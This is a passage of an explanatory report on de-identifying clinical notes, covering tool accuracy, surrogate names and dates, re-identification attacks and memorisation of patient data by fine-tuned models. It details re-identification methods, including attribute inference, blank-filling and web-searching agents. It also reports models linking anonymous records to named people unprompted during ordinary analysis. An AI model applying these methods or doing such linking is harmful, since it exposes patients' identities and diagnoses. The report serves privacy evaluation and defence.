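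That conclusion is too strong for medical notes. Changing one word in the middle of a 75-word note, about the average length here, lowers its score only to about 0.97. The average could therefore be 0.986 even if up to four in ten notes had one wrong word, such as "left" instead of "right". The true rate is probably much lower, since failures to remove identifiers also reduce the score.

A de-identified copy should match the original word for word except where labels replace identifiers, so a more direct check is to have a program compare the two and reject any copy with other differences. Neither the Oxford nor the Bordeaux team reports doing this. The check would protect against added text nearly as well as marking does, but staff would have to handle the rejected notes another way.

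### Medical details that disappear

A precision score gives the same weight to wrongly removing "the" as to wrongly removing a drug dose. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) studied how often the lost words matter. They tested several tools on 204 letters referring Canadian patients to rheumatologists and on 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries with fictitious identifiers added.

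One of the tools, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote each document, while the others marked identifiers. Its instructions were to replace the patient's identifiers, leave every other word and punctuation mark untouched, and not shorten the text. For each of several tools, the team took a random sample of 500 words that the tool had wrongly removed or changed, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each error mattered clinically. An example of an error that matters is the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking".

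The paper reports that Llama lost clinically relevant content most often in the sampled errors on the letters, in 89 of its 500, compared with 22 and 14 for two marking tools. But Llama made far fewer errors in total. Multiplying each tool's total by its share of relevant errors gives an estimate of how much medical content a typical document lost.

| | Words wrongly removed or changed | Clinically relevant share | Relevant words lost per document |
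|---|---|---|---|
| **Referral letters** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 (rewriting) | 2,404 | 18% | 2 |
| Deidentify, adjusted (marking) | 18,485 | 4% | 4 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio (marking) | 29,609 | 3% | 4 |
| **Discharge summaries** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 (rewriting) | 50,158 | 50% | 13 |
| Deidentify (marking) | 31,381 | 89% | 14 |
| ClinicalBERT (marking) | 16,532 | 53% | 4 |

By this estimate, Llama lost the least medical content on the letters. On the discharge summaries, it lost three times as much as ClinicalBERT, which may have had an advantage because its developers trained it on MIMIC notes. Marking protects a record against additions, but both designs lose medical content.

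Length may partly explain Llama's worse result on the discharge summaries, which were about twice as long as the letters. The F1 scores of Llama and two marking tools fell by 5% to 25% as documents got longer.

The physicians also rated the severity of each clinically relevant loss, counting it as severe if it could affect diagnosis or treatment. On the letters, 67 of Llama's 89 relevant errors were severe. The paper describes 70% to 80% of wrongly removed words as severe, but for Llama this is the share of clinically relevant ones only. Severe losses made up 13% of all its sampled errors on the letters and 39% on the discharge summaries.

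In 23 of the 500 cases counted as errors in the letters, Llama had removed a real patient identifier that the human reviewers had missed. Another 180 involved details of doctors or clinics, which Llama was instructed in the prompt to keep but which many hospitals would want to remove.

Reading samples is slow, so Aghakasiri and colleagues also built an automatic check. They gave Llama short matching passages from the original and de-identified text and asked it whether any clinically meaningful information had changed. Its answers agreed with human judgements more closely than an older measure based on diagnosis codes did. But the check raised many false alarms when Llama had also rewritten the discharge summaries. In one set, only eight of the 72 passages it flagged had lost clinically meaningful information.

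The check ignores the removal of most dates. That suits a doctor who wants to know the patient's illness, but not a researcher who needs the number of days between a test and an operation. Replacing dates with false ones can preserve those intervals.

### Why use false names and dates?

Many de-identification tools replace identifiers with surrogates, which are realistic substitutes, instead of labels. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford Medicine tool that changes "Mr. John Smith", seen on 15 March 2023 and called on 29 March, to "Mr. Flynn Singleton", seen on 25 March and called on 8 April. Both dates move ten days later, so they are still 14 days apart. The text also reads like an ordinary clinical note, which helps anyone training software on it.

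Surrogates can also hide identifiers that the tool missed, an effect researchers call "hiding in plain sight". Suppose a note mentions people's names 20 times and the tool catches 19 of them. If the tool blacks those out, the remaining name is obviously real, but if it replaces them with realistic names, a reader sees 20 plausible names and has no easy way to tell which one is real.

The protection has limits. A reader who is already looking for Ms Calloway will recognise her surname if the tool misses it. If the tool has changed "Calloway" to "Pemberton" everywhere else in the note, the one it missed will also stand out. And a reader who has the tool's list of surrogates will know that any name not on it is real. Posada and colleagues cite earlier work in which surrogates made missed identifiers harder to find, but they did not test this for their own tool.

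The missed name is also hidden from hospital staff who read only the finished note, so a reviewer needs to compare the note with the original.

### Keeping the false details consistent

Surrogates are useful for research only if each person keeps the same false name. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of inconsistent replacement. The original note calls the patient both "Alexander Miller" and "A Miller", and the doctor both "Jon Smith" and "J Smith". The de-identified version calls the patient both "Michael Johnson" and "J Clarke", and the doctor both "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper", so the two people appear to be four.

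The dates are also inconsistent. The patient's new birth date makes him 43 at the visit, but the note still mentions his 50th birthday. A researcher could not use such records to study whether patients do better when they keep seeing the same doctor, or at what age a disease begins. If the model instead gave two doctors the same surrogate, they would look like one person.

TIDE 2.0 uses a secret key, a long random number, to keep surrogates consistent. The code combines the key with each real name to choose a false one from a fixed list, so the same name always gets the same surrogate and the hospital doesn't have to store a table linking the two. The key also sets how far each patient's dates move, between three and 180 days in either direction. If the hospital uses a new key for another project, recipients can't link the two sets of records through the surrogates.

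In tests on made-up values, the same name always received the same surrogate, and every interval between dates was unchanged. But different names sometimes received the same surrogate because the list of surrogates is limited. This happened to 0.4% of names in a set of 2,000 and 3.3% in a set of 20,000. Over a third of identification numbers with three to five digits had the same problem. A method that works on the spelling of a name would also normally give "Calloway" and the typing error "Caloway" different surrogates, turning one patient into two.

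Das, Mandal and colleagues, who work at Oracle Health AI, address this with a system called G-RELIC. It stores the people in a patient's records as points in a graph, linked to their details and to each other. When a name comes up, the program first looks for someone with the same record number or similar identifier. If there is no match, it compares details such as names, sex, city and age, and calculates a weighted average:

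similarity = sum of (weight × closeness of each detail) ÷ sum of weights

If the best match scores above a threshold and passes further checks, the program treats the two mentions as the same person. Otherwise it adds a new person to the graph. "J Smith" and "Jon Smith" can therefore share a surrogate.

The team tested G-RELIC with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 400 documents about 50 patients. Half of the documents were real, and staff wrote or prepared the rest. G-RELIC used surrogates consistently for 92.5% of mentions, compared with 62.1% for an earlier method based on rules and prompts. It kept the time between events correct in 98% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier method.

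The order of events was correct in only 82% of cases. Moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days can't change their order, so the program must have missed some dates, misread them or moved them by different amounts. The design may contribute to this, because the program can choose another shift if a patient's stored shift gives an implausible result in a new document. The dates in that document may then no longer line up with those in documents already released.

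### Surrogates also hide inventions

When a tool replaces identifiers with labels, an invented name is easy to find, because the finished record should contain almost no names. With surrogates, every name in the output is false. Suppose a rewriting model has orders to use realistic names and produces this:

> Ms Pemberton came to clinic on 14 March with three weeks of wheezing at night. Dr Okafor will see her again.

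A reader can't tell whether Dr Okafor stands for a real doctor or the model made up the whole second sentence. Automatic counting also fails, because the unsupported share (the proportion of identifiers in the output that don't appear in the source) would be 100% even if the model had done its job perfectly.

The only remedy is to record every replacement. If the record shows that "Pemberton" replaced "Calloway" and "14 March" replaced "4 March", a program can account for those two changes and flag "Dr Okafor" as an addition. Marking provides this information automatically, because code makes each replacement. TIDE 2.0, for example, saves the marked passages before it alters any text, so staff can inspect them.

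Letting a rewriting model choose its own surrogates, the weakest of the arrangements described here, leaves no such list. The model could supply one on request, but that list would also be model output and might not match the replacements it made.

### How well do the 2026 tools work?

TIDE 2.0 and Burkin's DeidSharp both use marking and run on the hospital's own computers, so staff don't have to send identifiable notes to an outside company.

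DeidSharp returns nothing instead of a partly cleaned note if any of its detectors fails, or if the language model's answer breaks off and a second attempt doesn't fix it. A final step is meant to block any output that still contains an identifier from the patient's file, but Burkin could not test this step because his test data included no such files.

He also measured how much ordinary text each tool removed. On nursing notes, DeidSharp removed 0.15% of it when set for precision and 0.57% when set for recall, while Philter removed 7.8%. These figures don't show how much of the removed text was medically important, but even if all of it was, the loss was small. Processing took less than half a second for a nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary.

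To build the small model used in TIDE 2.0, the Stanford team had Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the identifiers in about 13,000 notes, then trained the small model to reproduce its marks (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026, *SHIELD*). On a separate set of 1,381 Stanford notes, Gemini's recall averaged 90% across nine types of identifier and the small model's averaged 81%. Locations were the hardest type, and none of the four large models the team tried found more than 66% of them.

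The small model, TIDE 2.0, found 88% of all identifiers in the Stanford notes but only 77% in notes from another institution. Its recall for hospital names fell from 79% to 39%. The team suspects that the model had learned Stanford's local names and formats, but did not examine the identifiers it missed.

Those figures overstate how much the tool leaks, because they count an identifier as missed if the tool gives it the wrong type, such as labelling a hospital as a town, or covers less than 80% of it. When type is ignored, the tool covered 99% of the identifying characters in the Stanford notes and 95% in the others. A wrong type produces the wrong kind of surrogate, which matters for research but doesn't expose the patient. The 5% left uncovered in the other notes could expose the patient, and even a fully cleaned note can sometimes identify someone through indirect details.

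None of these 2026 papers measures how accurately a current large model can rewrite a whole record. Such a model would probably copy far more faithfully than Gemma 7B did in 2024, but hospitals have little reason to rely on that, because marking the identifiers keeps the original wording without the model having to reproduce it.

Use on real patients' records has produced little evidence about accuracy so far. Oracle ran G-RELIC in a live system for a week, and it completed 98.7% of 1.18 million requests. Security rules barred staff from reading the charts, so the team could not check whether the names and dates were right.

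## Can a model work out identifiers that have been removed?

A model can sometimes work out a removed identifier from the details around it. In experiments, models did better than chance at guessing where patients lived, but naming a person usually required outside information, such as a patient list, news articles or a web search. Almost all of these experiments tested deliberate attempts to identify people, and none showed a model restoring a removed name, date or place when a user asked only for a summary.

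### How the remaining details point back to a person

Jiang and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A patient's identity affects a hospital note along three paths:

- identity → protected details, such as birth date and postcode → note
- identity → medical details, such as diagnoses → note
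- identity → everyday details, such as a job or hobby → note

De-identification cuts the first path by deleting the protected details, but it leaves the everyday and medical paths. A reader can use either one to infer what kind of person the note describes, and from that infer a deleted detail. Ms Calloway's everyday details narrow down her city, because few cities have cable cars. Medical details are usually less revealing, since people get asthma everywhere. But maps in the paper show that hospital death rates, lengths of stay and the burden of other illnesses vary between New York's postcodes, so medical details give a little information about an address.

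The paper calls this a paradox because the medical content that makes a note useful also ties it to the patient. The graph supports that in principle, but it doesn't show how much information each path carries. For example, a model could infer a good deal about a patient's age from a dementia diagnosis, but almost nothing about their surname.

### Guessing six facts about New York patients

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large academic hospital, and removed the identifiers with Philter. They then tried to predict six facts from what was left:

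- the patient's sex;
- the borough (one of New York's five, or "other");
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021;
- the month of the note;
- whether incomes in the patient's area were above or below the median;
- whether the patient had public or private insurance.

For each fact, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that can sort texts into categories. They trained each copy on the cleaned notes of 80% of the patients, labelled with the true answers from the hospital's records. They used another 10% of patients to choose the best version and the last 10%, about 17,000 people, to test it.

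BERT predicted all six facts better than chance, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. Sex was the easiest to predict, at over 99.7% accuracy, and the month was the hardest. Notes normally include "she" or "he", which Safe Harbor allows, so the result for sex is less alarming than it looks. Of the six facts, Safe Harbor would require a hospital to remove only the borough and the month.

The paper measures borough predictions by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For Brooklyn, the AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Brooklyn patient as likelier to live there than a randomly chosen patient from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model 100%. An AUC of 78% doesn't mean that the model named the right borough for 78% of patients.

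| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.0% |
| Diagnosis only | 58.6% |
| Cleaned note | 78.4% |
| Identified note | 82.8% |

The diagnosis alone helped only slightly, while the cleaned note helped much more. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two rows that most of the risk comes from content people think is safe to share.

The gap is weak evidence for that. If an identified note gave the patient's address, almost any reader could name the borough, so an AUC of only 82.8% suggests that most of the notes didn't contain an address or that BERT made poor use of it. BERT also reads at most 512 tokens at once, and many hospital notes are longer than that. The results of the comparison would be very different if every note began with an address.

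Some of the signal in the cleaned notes may also come from identifiers that Philter missed. In Burkin's tests, it failed to mask about a sixth of the identifying characters in discharge summaries. The New York hospital has three sites, and the name of a Brooklyn clinic would reveal many patients' borough without the model having to infer it from their illness or hobbies.

### From a guess to a patient

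The second half of the experiment turned these guesses into an attack. Suppose the model thinks that a note describes a privately insured woman from Brooklyn, seen in March 2019. The attacker searches a patient database for everyone who fits and picks one of them at random. The chance of picking the right person is

chance that the group contains the patient × (1 ÷ number of people in the group)

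The attacker can also accept more than one possible value, such as Brooklyn or Queens. This makes the group more likely to contain the patient, but also larger. If a group of 59 people has a 20% chance of containing the patient, for example, the overall chance of identifying the patient is 0.34%.

The team tested all 5,760 combinations of hedging across the six facts. The best combination gave a 0.34% chance of singling out the patient, or about one in 300. Always guessing the most common values gave a 0.0091% chance at best, so the language model improved the odds about 37-fold.

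To carry out this attack, the attacker needs the full patient list, including the month and year of each person's note and their type of insurance. A voter register doesn't include those details. The attacker also needs labelled notes from the same hospital to train BERT, and someone with that much access to a hospital's files may already know who the patients are. The calculation multiplies the success rates for the six facts as if their errors were independent, which may make the result too high or too low.

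In other ways the attack is weak. It ignores the patient's age, job and hobbies when it chooses within the group, although these could be enough to identify the patient. Jiang and colleagues argue that a larger model with web access would do better, which seems likely. The average also hides differences between patients, since someone with an unusual combination of traits may be in a group of two or three.

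However, the paper's warning about scale is wrong. It applies the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans in urban areas and concludes that more than 800,000 people are exposed. But that population is about 16,000 times larger than the test group, so each matching group would also be about 16,000 times larger, and a random pick from it would be that much less likely to be right. With the same six facts, the expected number of correct picks would stay at about 58 (0.34% of 17,000) regardless of the database's size.

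### Matching notes to patient profiles

In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) skipped the separate guesses and trained a program to match redacted notes directly to patients. The program uses two small neural networks. RoBERTa processes the note, and TAPAS, which handles tables, processes a patient's profile of up to 14 fields, including birth date, address, record number, sex and race. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and the program picks the patient whose list most closely matches the note's.

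The notes came from heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Three de-identification tools masked them to different degrees, and the program trained on notes masked in the same way as the test notes. With almost nothing masked, it matched about 90% of the notes to the right patient. ClinicalBERT gave the best protection, cutting this to about 40% with 5% of the text masked. With more than 20% masked, the program still matched 9%. The database held several thousand patients, so a random guess would be right less than once in 1,000 tries.

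The 9% is far above the 0.34% in the other New York experiment, partly because these profiles contained exact addresses and record numbers. The program could match any of these directly if a tool missed it. The error analysis attributes about half of the correct matches in heavily masked notes to indirect identifiers. Its example is a patient whom the program recognised by age, sex and city, but Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the city. The 9% therefore includes matches that resulted from failed masking as well as from inference.

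The choice of notes also raised the figure, so an ordinary note would be harder to match. When the team used each patient's first note, the program matched only 5%. They then picked notes with as many profile fields as possible near the beginning and let the program read 512 tokens instead of 128, which raised accuracy on the training notes to 90%.

Morris and colleagues present the program mainly as a test that a hospital can run before releasing notes. It is better suited to that than to estimating what outsiders can do, because the hospital has the profiles and the tens of thousands of training notes that the method needs.

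### Filling in the blanks

BERT and the DIRI program choose from a fixed list of answers, so they can't write a missing name into a text. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had language models fill in the blanks in redacted versions of 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 synthetic clinical notes. A search program first finds background documents that resemble the redacted text. A second program picks the passages most relevant to one blank, and a language model reads them and writes its guess. The process repeats until no blanks remain.

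The table shows how often a small fine-tuned model restored the exact original words.

| Background available | Rulings: all blanks | Rulings: direct identifiers | Synthetic notes: all blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| General documents | 11.3% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Originals of the other texts | 14.3% | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| Originals of all texts | 66.0% | 28.6% | 90.9% |

Without background documents, the model restored no direct identifiers in the rulings. This fits the causal graph, because the facts of a case may suggest a country or a year but give almost no clue to a surname. In the last row, the model only had to find the unredacted copy and read the answer from it. The paper's headline figure of 80% comes from the same setting, the easiest one, applied to Wikipedia biographies.

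The model did better on the clinical notes, but the patients were simulated and the notes closely resemble one another. An entity recogniser had also masked everything it detected, whether or not the text identified anyone, so some blanks may have been easy to guess. The rise to 42% is more relevant to hospitals. Each patient had up to ten notes, so names missing from one note could appear in the unredacted originals of the others. One leaked note can therefore help someone recover names redacted from the rest.

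*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), a follow-up on the same rulings, used Qwen3 4B, a newer small model that can reason at length before it answers. The model restored 5% to 8% of direct identifiers when given general background and up to 81.5% when given the original rulings. Even the general background gave the model a lot of help, since it included articles and blog posts that another model had written about the same cases.

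Reasoning seems to help models find names in the documents they are given, but hardly helps them guess names that aren't there. With reasoning, the best score for all blanks rose from 48.7% to 57.2% when models had the original documents, but only from 14.5% to 15.3% when they didn't.

An older study had a similar result. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tried to identify people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which checked the guesses. Two models trained on Swiss legal text each identified the same person and no one else. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the 50 most promising rulings, and it responded that the person's name wasn't in the text.

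The team then tested GPT-4 on seven cases in which they had already identified the person by hand from newspapers. A search program retrieved passages from a collection of about 1,700 articles, and GPT-4 used them to identify five of the seven people, though it gave the full name in only one case. The two people it missed had been the easiest for the humans to identify.

### Models that can search the web

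Current models can collect background information themselves, so the work needed to identify someone protects people much less than it did in 2023. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work. Each was based on a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about themselves. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers, then told models to identify the interviewee, usually allowing up to ten web searches.

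The five best set-ups, which used Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and two Gemini models, each named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Without searching, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek-V4 Flash named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews from what they had learned in training. When a search brought up the right name, the models identified it as the answer 91% of the time, so the hard part was finding the right page.

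The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 89% to 97% of the names that a model marked as high-confidence were correct. An attacker could run such a model over thousands of records and keep only those names.

Most patients would be harder to identify than these interviewees, who had all chosen to publish details of their lives. A patient's asthma and next of kin are rarely on a public page. Even among the interviewees, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li explain that a professor's employer, subject and publications are easy to look up and together fit one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

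Identification rates are lower on real data. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published. Repeated runs produced 43 consistent matches (3.4%), but nobody outside Anthropic could confirm them. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model with web access 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They chose histories with revealing details, and the model produced ten names that the team could corroborate. In 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked, it identified one person.

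Wen and Li then tested several protections on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. The table gives the average success rate of 12 set-ups.

| Protection | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

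Masking names did little because the interviews already contained few of them. The clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years. After masking, at least one model still identified 85% of the interviewees. Paraphrasing helped, but the models still identified 46% of them on average.

False details worked better than paraphrasing, though they also make a record less accurate. When some true details remained, several models treated the false ones as transcription errors because they didn't fit, and still gave the right name. The surrogates in a medical record could fail in the same way if they conflict with the rest of the text.

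The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect, but an attacker would leave it out. It also changed the models' answers more than their search results. In 37% of the answers that gave no name, the model had found the correct name in its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly under this instruction, but the person's name appeared in its search results for 62% of interviews. A hospital that logs a model's searches would have the name in the log.

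Wrong answers can also do harm, since linking a medical record to the wrong person would attach a diagnosis to a stranger. When the right name was in the search results but a model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

### What happens when nobody asks for a name?

In all the attacks above, the researchers built or instructed the system to recover something hidden. The nearest evidence about ordinary use comes from a test in which Ko and colleagues asked models business questions, such as whether customers who write product reviews spend more over time. Each case has two tables of ten records, one identifying people and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both.

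Claude 4.5 matched the anonymous record to the right person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25% to 50%, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. GPT-5 was evidently able to make the match, because its rate rose to between 80% and 90% when the user openly asked for the person who appeared in both tables instead of asking only for analysis.

A privacy instruction lowered the average rates on the harmless questions to 7% for Claude, 5% for o4-mini and zero for GPT-5. Claude's score for completing the task fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.92.

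These figures are a poor guide to what models do when summarising. The team designed each question to require both tables, and matching the rows is a natural way to combine them. The paper also says the scripted conversation "elicits an identity hypothesis", which an ordinary request for analysis wouldn't do. Each rate is based on 20 cases, so Claude's 80% is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%.

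A model that summarises a single redacted note has no other records to match it with. But if the software also gives it the clinic's appointment list, the patient's earlier letters or a web search, the model has the kind of outside information that made the deliberate attacks succeed, and could use it to identify the patient without being asked.

Without such material, a model is more likely to restore a place or a date than a name. Ms Calloway's job suggests a city, but the note contains no similar clue to the name of her next of kin.

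The usual test data would also hide such a case, because outside researchers can't check a filled MIMIC blank against the real value.

Researchers who use fictitious identities know the right answer. But if a program assigns the identities at random, as it did for Hughes and colleagues, a patient's home town has no connection with their job or illness, so even a very capable model would have nothing to infer it from.

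## Could a name the model adds belong to a real patient in its training data?

It could, if the training data included records that still contained patients' names. Models trained on such records have reproduced names, dates and diagnoses in tests designed to extract them. But a match with the training data can also be a coincidence. In one experiment, a model that had not been trained on a hospital's records still generated hundreds of names that occur in them.

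### How a model stores a passage

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that each actual next token in a passage becomes more probable. Most of these adjustments capture general patterns, such as "budesonide" often following "inhaled". A next of kin's name follows no such pattern, so the model can get better at predicting "Joan Petrie" only by linking the name to the words around it in the patient's record. Once the link is strong enough that the model produces the name when given those words, it has *memorised* the name.

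A model's chance of reproducing a whole passage is the product of its chances of producing each token in turn. If training has raised the probability of each token to 99%, the model will reproduce a 30-token passage in full 74% of the time. At 50% per token, it would do so about once in a billion attempts. The record exists in the model only as these raised probabilities, so there is no file to find and delete.

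Training on a passage repeatedly raises the probabilities further. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a sentence about one patient can occur many times. Fine-tuning adds to the repetition by going over a small set of similar records several times.

The evidence is mixed, however, on whether models are more likely to leak identifiers that are repeated often in their training data. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) trained BERT-type models on medical and legal texts and found that the most repeated identifiers leaked most. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between repetition and leakage in a small Llama model fine-tuned on German discharge summaries. The number of times a name occurred explained 24% of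 the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. The team suspects that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

Stopping training early is only a partial remedy. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* that memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass over the records, but diagnostic accuracy on new patients didn't peak until the seventh.

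### Giving the model the start of a record

The usual test for memorisation, which Li and colleagues applied to several medical models, has four steps:

1. Take a document from the training data and cut it after the first 50 to 500 tokens.
2. Give the model the first part and let it write up to 500 more tokens.
3. Compare the result with the real continuation, and count a match if at least 30 consecutive tokens are identical.
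4. Repeat the test with a similar model that has not had the medical training.

Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained partly on MIMIC notes, produced a match for 15.3% of the notes tested, compared with 0.1% for a general Llama 2 model. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although Llama 2 was the smaller model and larger models memorise more. MIMIC notes have blanks in place of names, so these matches are very unlikely to expose a patient's name.

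In their second test, the team did use identifiable records. They fine-tuned two models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. The table shows the percentage of records that produced a match before and after fine-tuning.

| Tokens in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Med-Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 → 2.3 | 0.0 → 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 → 3.9 | 0.1 → 7.5 |
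| 200 | 0.7 → 17.3 | 1.0 → 22.3 |
| 500 | 7.2 → 28.2 | 8.8 → 30.5 |

Given 500-token prompts, both models matched 7% to 9% of the records before training on any of them. Hospital notes are repetitive and use standard wording, so a model can probably produce many 30-token matches by imitating the prompt. The increase after fine-tuning is therefore a better measure of memorisation than the final match rate.

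A match with the training data may also reveal nothing about any person. Li and colleagues read 800 matching passages from Meditron, a model trained on guidelines and research articles. They found that 192 were copies of the same disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc, and another 118 contained drug information, which a medical model should learn.

The Yale results are more worrying. Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the corresponding patient's record: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names included doctors as well as patients. The paper's main text doesn't give this count for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the 3,192 may have matched by chance. Checking an identifier against the full record also can't show whether the model memorised it during training or copied it from the prompt.

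The team then read 200 outputs that resembled the original records and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detector had missed. They argue that removing identifiers before training may not be enough. But 23 of the 30 were mentions of the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows, so they are weak evidence for this claim.

### What the prompter already knows

Few outsiders have the opening lines of a patient's notes, so Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, varied how much the prompter knows about the patient. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes, with identifiers left in, from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. Every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV.

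The team then had the model write a note about a particular patient. When the prompt gave only facts such as age, sex, occupation and number of children, 4.8% of the output matched the patient's real notes in runs of 30 or more tokens. The share was 85.6% when the prompt gave the details of the latest visit and the opening sections of that visit's note.

The share of outputs containing at least one memorised passage rose most when the prompt included the patient's name, birth date, latest visit date, doctor and practice, all of which might appear in an appointment reminder. With these details, the share reached 95.9%. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, although the prompt described only one visit.

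Much of the memorised text was harmless. At this level, 36% of it was template wording, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient doesn't have. Of the memorised passages, 45% also occurred in other patients' notes, and about one in 20 occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Among the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes, which suggests copying text between notes increases memorisation.

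A model can also guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. To account for this, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. The table shows the AUC averaged over six sensitive diagnoses, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Details in the prompt | AUC for patients in the training data | Advantage over similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
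| Age, sex, occupation and family | 52.8% | 0.0 points |
| The same, plus name | 56.8% | 2.0 points |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 59.3% | 2.4 points |
| Name, birth date, visit date, doctor and practice | 73.9% | 22.3 points |

Only the last row shows clear evidence of memorisation. The AUC for abortion in that row was 91%, but the team calculated AUC only from outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. On average across all the prompts, about a third of outputs mentioned abortion.

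These results matter for a hospital that trains a model on its own notes and then uses it to summarise new ones. A clinic note normally gives the patient's name, birth date, visit date and doctor, so a request to summarise one would normally contain the details that worked best as a prompt. The model could then add something from the patient's older notes, such as a former address. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test summaries, and their model had not been trained further to act as an assistant.

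### When a match is a coincidence

Szep and colleagues provide the best evidence on coincidental name matches. They used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name, and let it continue. Llama 3.2 1B wrote the correct name once before fine-tuning and once after.

The team also counted every name in the output that occurred anywhere in the records. Before fine-tuning, the model produced 1,940 such matches, covering 719 distinct names. The records are private, so it must have written common German names or repeated names from the prompt. After fine-tuning, the number of matches fell to 1,604 but the number of distinct names rose to 1,334, so the number of matches alone doesn't show how much the model remembered.

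Fine-tuning generally had little effect on correct completions. Of the seven models compared, only one completed more distinct names correctly after fine-tuning, while three completed fewer. The names appeared only in the models' input, never in the answers they learned to write. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, learned to write entire notes, which may be why it memorised so much more.

The chance that a name the model adds matches one in the training data by coincidence depends on how common the name is. If a share *q* of people have the name and the training data names *N* people, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The same formula gives the chance of at least one leaked word in a record.

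Suppose a model adds "next of kin: Joan Smith" to Ms Calloway's summary, and its training data contains the names of 27,000 people. If one person in 200 is called Joan and one in 100 is called Smith, and the two are independent, one in 20,000 is called Joan Smith. Even if the model made up the name, there is then a 74% chance that at least one person in the data has it, so finding a Joan Smith there would be almost no evidence of a leak.

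If only one person in 20,000 is called Petrie, one in four million is called Joan Petrie, and the chance that a made-up Joan Petrie matches a patient in the training data falls to 0.7%. A match would then be fairly good evidence that the model recalled the name. But if the model had made up 1,000 names as rare as this one, about seven would match someone by chance. A correct telephone number beside the name would be much stronger evidence, because a seven-digit number has ten million possible values.

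### Telling recall from invention

The most direct check is to search the training data for the name. Ronaghi and colleagues searched all 378,035 notes with a program that looks for many passages at once, and a hospital could search its own fine-tuning data the same way. Outsiders can't search the original training data of most commercial models, because companies such as Meta don't publish it. A search can also miss a memorised name if the record spells it differently or puts the surname first.

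Another check is to give the same prompt to a model that never trained on the record. Boutet and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which researchers train one model with the record and another without it, and repeat this for many subsets of the data. This takes too much computation for large models. A hospital can more easily test the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that version also writes "Joan Petrie", the fine-tuning records are probably not the source.

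A third method changes the prompt slightly. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, used it on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC's coded diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of free text. When the model predicted a sensitive diagnosis, the team changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If the prediction stayed the same at similar ages, it probably came from a general pattern. If it disappeared after a small change, the model may have memorised that patient.

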